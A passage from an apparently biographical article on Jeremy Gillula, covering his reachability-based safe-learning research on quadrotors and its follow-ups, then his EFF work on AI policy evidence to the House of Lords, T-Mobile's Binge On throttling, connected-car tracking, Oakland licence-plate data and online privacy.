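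The second experiment showed the danger of learning a bound from too little data. The quadrotor started with the same ±1.5 bound and a hand-tuned controller. After 10 seconds of flight the computer fitted a Gaussian process, and about 2 seconds later the quadrotor was flying with a new, larger safe set, which was too large. As the quadrotor descended, it measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bound, and the confidence check repeatedly stopped it from approaching the ground. A second fit, based on 20 seconds of data, produced a safe set between the first two in size, and the check did not intervene again. IGSOLR had no such check between updates.

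For the third experiment, the team used a lighter quadrotor, which wind affects more, with a bound of ±2 metres per second squared. The vehicle followed a slow up-and-down path. At about 45 seconds, they switched on a floor fan that blew sideways and slightly upwards, so the airflow was strongest near the ground. The quadrotor's effort to stay level disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. Without the confidence check, it struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the discrepancy, climbed away and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight.

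The fan test is the most persuasive of the three because the error came from a physical disturbance rather than a false number fed to the computer. It also goes beyond what the theorems cover. They assume that the disturbance is a fixed function of the state, but switching on a fan changes it over time, and the vehicle used only the local check. Fisac and colleagues therefore describe the result as evidence that the local check is an effective "best-effort approach" in more general conditions. The fan's strongest airflow was confined to one part of the room, so the quadrotor had somewhere safe to go. If a disturbance exceeded the bound everywhere, there would be no correct level to retreat to.

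### The cost of more state variables

All these flights used a model with only two state variables, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with 50 points for each of ten variables has nearly $10^{17}$ points, and at a thousandth of a second per point the calculation would take about three million years.

In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) built directly on the 2014 and 2017 papers to handle a ten-variable quadrotor model. They first split the model into two four-variable parts for the two horizontal directions and one two-variable part for vertical motion. Each four-variable grid had about six million points. Unlike the split used for the backflip, this one gives exact results because each part's equations are self-contained.

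They then sped up updates to the safe set when the disturbance bound changes. An update took 3.1 hours with the split alone, and 22 minutes when the computer started from the previous value function, a technique called warm-starting. Solving first on a coarse grid and then refining the answer on a fine one cut the time to about 2 minutes. In a full simulation with other software running, updates took 3.3 minutes on average.

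A quadrotor in a sudden wind can't wait 3.3 minutes for protection. In the simulation it retreated to a higher level of the old value function until the new one was ready, as in the 2014 method. Herbert and colleagues call this retreat overly conservative, and a smaller, two-variable simulation shows why. A fan on the ground blew the quadrotor upwards. The quadrotor first treated the wind as a threat, but after the update it could descend again because the wind helped keep it off the floor.

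The exact split works only for some systems. This model assumes that the quadrotor stays close to level, which separates the two horizontal directions, so it cannot describe a backflip. The ten-variable demonstration was a simulation that used a conventional controller instead of a learning one. It shows that the safety calculation can scale to a useful quadrotor model, but not that a real quadrotor can learn safely with ten variables.

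Besides the computation required, Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, object that methods combining Gaussian processes with reachability can assume an error that does not depend on the control input. Robot arms easily violate this assumption. If an arm picks up an object of unknown weight, the error in its predicted acceleration grows with the force its motors apply. The objection applies to Fisac and colleagues' framework, whose Gaussian process learns the disturbance as a function of the state alone.

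Shih and colleagues instead train a safety controller in simulation on many versions of the robot, with different masses and other physical properties. During operation, the computer estimates the real robot's properties and simulates the safety controller from the current state. If the simulated robot stays clear of danger by a set margin, the task controller may act. This avoids the grid, and in simulation it worked on an eight-variable quadrotor and a six-variable robot arm. However, it loses the safety guarantee, because the safety value is an approximation from a learned controller and a limited set of simulations.

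### Its place in research on safe exploration

Researchers use the term safe exploration for the wider problem of how a learning system can try unfamiliar actions without causing serious harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, includes it as one of five problems. Two of the approaches it describes are close to GSOLR. One lets a system act freely within a region known to be safe, as when a quadcopter is far from the ground. The other lets the quadcopter dive towards the ground as long as a trusted controller can pull it out in time.

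The agenda does not cite Gillula, Akametalu or Fisac, but it does cite two older reachability papers that Tomlin wrote with other colleagues, in 1999 and 2005. Its authors wrote that they knew of no work combining reachability analysis with methods for detecting when a model fails on unfamiliar data. The 2014 paper had already done a version of this, although for one physical disturbance and two state variables, a much simpler case than the speech systems and other learned models the agenda discusses.

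The survey *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018) describes guaranteed safe online learning for an aerial robot with a limited field of view, the approach in Gillula and Tomlin's tracking experiment. Another survey, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), cites both IGSOLR and the framework by Fisac and colleagues. Among papers proposing new methods, *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) cites the tracking paper and the framework, and *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) cites the 2014 paper. These citations show that researchers still regard the work as part of the field's literature. The paper by Herbert and colleagues is stronger evidence of influence, because it extends the method and repeats one of its experiments.

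More recently, researchers have faced the same problem of an uncertain bound in robots that learn from camera images. These robots aren't given state variables like altitude and speed, but they can learn a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. Some researchers have built safety filters that approximate Hamilton-Jacobi reachability inside such models, but Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) note in *Pixels to Proofs* that most methods of this kind lack formal guarantees.

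Their own method bounds the world model's prediction errors using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets the bound from errors on data held back from training. To keep the total failure probability to 5% over ten steps, the method allows each step at most a 0.5% chance of failure, which requires at least 199 held-back examples for a finite bound. The planner then computes which states the robot could reach with errors up to that size and chooses actions that keep all of them safe. Nath and colleagues report better safety and more frequent success than earlier methods in simulation and on hardware. The guarantee assumes that errors during operation follow the same pattern as those in the held-back data, so a change in conditions like the fan could invalidate this bound too.

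## Gillula's public writing on technology and AI at EFF

At EFF, Gillula wrote mostly about what companies and governments do with people's data. The fullest statement on AI under his name is evidence that EFF sent on 6 September 2017 to a UK House of Lords committee studying AI policy. He signed it with his colleagues Peter Eckersley and Jamie Williams, and the document doesn't show who drafted which part. They wrote on EFF's behalf, so it states EFF's positions and is not a personal statement.

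### The evidence to the House of Lords

In *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation*, Eckersley, Gillula and Williams (2017) answered six of the committee's questions. They defined AI broadly to include simple machine learning, because simple systems were already having a large effect on society.

They assessed the pace of progress using an EFF project that tracked results on published machine learning benchmarks and showed rapid advances on a wide range of problems. They called any forecast highly uncertain, but saw evidence that machine learning could have significant economic effects within 20 years. They also saw "some possibility" of drastically transformative AI within 10 to 30 years, or between 2027 and 2047.

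The committee also asked about companies whose hold on data gives them a monopoly. Eckersley and colleagues replied that machine learning needed an enormous number of examples, which usually only large technology companies had. To build a better spam filter, for instance, researchers need large samples of real email, which email providers can't safely share. Two techniques might help: federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place, and differential privacy, which adds noise to hide any one person's contribution. The three doubted these would close the gap. They saw no clearly sound competition policy specific to AI and recommended that governments support open research datasets instead.

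Their answer on ethics first discussed unfair predictions. When a system lacks relevant information about a person, it may rely on a poor substitute, a problem called omitted variable bias. A system that predicts educational achievement without data on intelligence or persistence might use postal codes instead, and so underrate able, hard-working people from poor areas.

They also warned that machine learning can sift surveillance data without the labour East Germany needed to watch its population, which was one informant for every 6.5 citizens. They concluded that algorithms should access a person's data only with that person's consent and control, or under a proper warrant. EFF took no view on the right employment policy but urged societies to plan for the possibility of far fewer well-paid jobs.

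They argued that transparency requirements should depend on the stakes. Systems that governments use, or that make financial decisions about people, should be completely open, with access to the algorithm and its training data and regular, published audits required by law. For search engines and news feeds, whose algorithms are valuable trade secrets, they thought it might be enough to let outsiders test for discrimination.

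EFF was generally sceptical of regulating technology, and the three considered most aspects of AI too speculative and immature to regulate. But they thought regulators should consider requiring organisations to measure and report bias in systems already in use. One difficulty is that some standards of fairness are incompatible. Suppose a lender checks two groups of 100 people, of whom 60 in the first group and 20 in the second will default. In each group, its system catches three quarters of the defaulters, and three quarters of the people it flags will default. It therefore flags 60 people in the first group, 15 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 5 of them wrongly. The system treats the groups equally by those two measures, but it wrongly flags 37.5% of the reliable borrowers in the first group and only about 6% in the second. Eckersley and colleagues suggested that organisations might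 have to choose one standard, justify it and report how far they fall short of the others.

They treated the "right to explanation" in the EU's data protection law as an experiment for the UK to watch. If a model uses inputs that people can describe, such as a driver's age and habits, it should be possible to explain its output statistically, even for a complex neural network. For images and video, they were unsure whether accurate, simple explanations would always exist. They advised the government to regulate systems by their effects and area of use rather than their technique, since a sentencing algorithm can be unfair without using a neural network.

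### AI safety and the longer term

The evidence contains little on AI safety. Eckersley and colleagues expected ethical and safety questions to become more complicated as AI grew more autonomous. They noted that safety research was growing, and described it as work to make systems act fairly and as expected.

Looking further ahead, they asked what it would mean to share the planet with other types of intelligence. They called such topics "extremely speculative" and thought academic research and science fiction could address them more usefully than policy. They made an exception for computer security, because highly transformative AI would make insecure computers much more dangerous. They wanted governments to fund secure infrastructure and defensive systems in advance.

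They did not discuss AI systems that escape human control, the risk of human extinction, or limits on building more capable systems. They also did not mention Gillula's research on safe robot learning. General searches on his name return no statement by him on recent AI systems.

### Testing T-Mobile's video service

Gillula also argued from technical evidence in his other work at EFF. In November 2015 the US phone company T-Mobile launched Binge On, which let customers watch video from participating services without using up their data allowance. T-Mobile said that it "optimized" video for phones. In January 2016 EFF published an article testing that claim, which Boing Boing's *T-Mobile's "Binge On" is just throttling for all video* (2016) credits to Gillula.

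EFF put a video on one of its own servers and fetched it with a phone on T-Mobile's network. The phone streamed the video in a browser, downloaded it as a file, and downloaded it again with a name and label that hid that it was a video. For comparison, the phone also downloaded a large file that was not a video. Each test ran once over an ordinary connection and once over an encrypted one. T-Mobile couldn't see the contents of the encrypted connection, so that run showed the speed without Binge On. EFF used the same phone and location throughout, at about the same time of day, and measured the speed every five seconds for about five minutes in each test.

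With Binge On enabled, T-Mobile limited video to about 1.5 megabits per second, even when the phone could receive data faster. The limit applied to downloads as well as streams, to the disguised video file, and to video from services that had not joined the programme. EFF found that the original video and the downloaded copy had identical hashes (short codes calculated from a file's contents), so T-Mobile had not altered the video.

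Slowing the connection works only if the server can switch to a lower-quality version. Otherwise, a ten-minute video that needs 3 megabits per second takes 20 minutes to arrive at 1.5 megabits per second, and playback keeps stopping.

The test used only one phone in one place, but T-Mobile confirmed the main finding when EFF asked. Its only "optimization" was to reduce the bandwidth and rely on the video service to adapt. The disguised file shows that the network did not depend on names and labels to recognize video. Boing Boing inferred that T-Mobile was inspecting the contents of its customers' traffic, while T-Mobile told EFF that it detected patterns typical of video without examining the content. The test cannot show which account is correct.

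EFF argued that the slowdown broke the net neutrality rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. The rules barred internet providers from degrading traffic because of its content or type, except for reasonable network management. T-Mobile limited video whether or not the network was busy, so EFF thought the exception could not apply. Roberts (2016), in *T-Mobile and the Fuss Over ‘Free’ Phone Streaming*, wrote that EFF's technical findings had "so far held up" but that legal experts were reluctant to call the programme illegal. Later that month, however, the net neutrality scholar Barbara van Schewick (2016) wrote in *T-Mobile’s Binge On Violates Key Net Neutrality Principles* that slowing all video seemed to violate the rule against throttling.

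T-Mobile's chief executive, John Legere, replied that critics who called this throttling were "playing semantics", because customers could switch Binge On off, according to MacRumors' *T-Mobile CEO Responds to 'Binge On' Controversy, Announces 14 New Partners* (2016). He also swore at EFF in a video. Legere was calmer in *Open Letter to Consumers about Binge On* (2016), where he apologized for offending EFF but defended the programme. He confirmed that Binge On tried to detect and adjust all video, and said customers could watch up to three times as much on the same allowance. He also wrote that T-Mobile had told every customer by email and text message before turning it on, whereas Roberts had reported that subscribers received no notice of the slowdowns.

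In March 2016 YouTube joined Binge On, as Arbel (2016) reported. Google, which owns YouTube, announced that customers could turn Binge On off by text message or with two taps in an app, and that video services could opt out of having their streams slowed. These changes met part of EFF's complaint, but EFF had most wanted T-Mobile to leave Binge On off until a customer chose it, and Google described only easier ways to turn it off. Google said it had raised concerns with T-Mobile for months, so it is unclear how much EFF contributed to the changes.

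### Tracking cars

Gillula wrote about vehicles again in 2017, when the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed that new cars should constantly broadcast their position and movements to prevent collisions. Each message would carry a certificate proving that it came from a genuine vehicle. To make cars hard to track, NHTSA planned to give each one 20 certificates a week, and the car would switch between them every five minutes.

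In *Connected Cars Workshop and P175403*, Gillula, Schoen and colleagues (2017) argued on EFF's behalf that rotating through 20 certificates would not protect drivers. A car would use all 20 in 100 minutes and then start again, so anyone who had linked them could recognize the car for the rest of the week.

The messages would make the linking easy because they included the car's dimensions and its path over at least the last 300 metres. A car moving at 15 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover that distance, so for 20 seconds after a switch, messages under the new certificate would still include part of the route that the car had broadcast under the old one.

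New certificates the following week would not help much either, because people tend to repeat their journeys. Gillula and his co-signers cited a study of 1.5 million people in which four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. They warned that machine learning would make such matching quick and easy, though they acknowledged it might not be perfectly accurate.

Unlike the Binge On article, this argument was based on a design, not a test. It also assumed that someone would build a large network of receivers. The signatories answered that a market for vehicle locations already existed. They said that one company that photographs licence plates had more than two billion records, and that radio receivers, unlike cameras, would not need a line of sight.

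Their argument about cost is weaker. NHTSA put the cost at $2.2 billion to $5 billion a year, and Gillula and colleagues multiplied this by 15 years to conclude that the public would see no benefit until it had spent $33 billion to $75 billion. But NHTSA expected the plan's gains to catch up with its costs between 2029 and 2036, so some of the gains must come before then.

They concluded that NHTSA should not recommend the technology, let alone require it, until the agency had solved the privacy and security problems. EFF later announced that Gillula, whom it described as a "former autonomous vehicle researcher", would make the case at a federal workshop that June.

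Two years earlier he had studied vehicle tracking with real data. Police in Oakland, California, drove cars with cameras that recorded the licence plates they passed. EFF obtained eight days of records and published an analysis in January 2015. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Letter to Berkeley City Council* (2023) attributes the analysis to Dave Maass and Gillula. The cameras had recorded 48,717 different plates a total of 63,272 times, and about four-fifths of those plates only once. Gillula told the radio station KALW what bothered him: "It's the recording of everyone's location and the retention of that data."

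Maass and Gillula laid the licence plate reads over census maps and found that police scanned poorer neighbourhoods disproportionately. Government Technology's *Oakland Releases Automated License Plate Reader Data* suggested that this was because poorer areas tend to have more crime and so more police. The EFF analysis had compared the scans with recorded crime and found that they matched poorly, with few scans in the southeast of the city despite similar levels of crime. Because it made this comparison by eye, without a statistical test, it weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

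EFF was open about the limits of its analysis. It had asked for a week of data from Ramadan to see whether police were targeting mosques, and reported little sign that they were. It released the data without plate numbers so that others could check the work, and corrected its count of obvious misreads, such as road signs recorded as plates, from 134 to 150. That count can't include misreads that look like another driver's plate, which are the kind most likely to lead police to the wrong person.

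### Privacy and security

In the podcast *Data Threats*, Kennedy (2014) asked Gillula about his job, and he agreed that part of it was translating between lawyers and technologists. He explained that an encrypted connection hides what is on a web page but not which site a person visited or when. Email was less secure because it could travel unencrypted once it left the sender's provider. Google and Yahoo were then working on encryption that only the recipient could undo. Gillula welcomed it because it would keep out eavesdroppers and might also stop the email companies from reading the messages. Police would then have to ask the user for them, and he thought people should know when the government demands their information.

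He and Eckersley explained the link between privacy and security in an article that BillMoyers.com published in March 2017. At the time, Congress was about to repeal FCC rules that required internet providers to get permission before selling customers' personal information or using their browsing history for advertising. In EFF's version of the article, privacy means that people decide who can see their information, and security lets them enforce that decision.

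The article names five risks. Providers that collect browsing histories create a target for hackers. If they decrypt traffic to read it, they may weaken its encryption, as happened to 54% of intercepted connections in a study the article cites. Adverts inserted into web pages can break the pages' security features. Tracking numbers added to a customer's traffic let any website follow that customer, even after they delete cookies. Monitoring software installed on phones needs deep access to the system, which a hacker could exploit.

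The first risk follows directly from collecting the data. The others depend on what providers would choose to do, and the article's prediction that they "will resume and accelerate" these practices is overconfident. Verizon had inserted tracking numbers and several providers had installed monitoring software, but many of those providers had backed down after public anger.

Falcon and Gillula (2017) also opposed the repeal in a Fortune opinion piece, *Congress Is Trying to Take Away Your Online Privacy*. Congress passed the repeal that month by narrow and largely party-line votes, according to the law firm Cooley's *Congress Has Repealed the FCC’s Privacy Rules* (2017).

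Gillula also led the EFF team that built software for the same purpose. InfoconDB lists three of its tools. HTTPS Everywhere was a browser extension that switched to encrypted connections on websites that offered them, and Certbot helps website operators set up that encryption. Privacy Badger is a browser extension that blocks hidden trackers. The team also used this experience to advise EFF's lawyers and activists, the press and the public on the technical side of policy questions.
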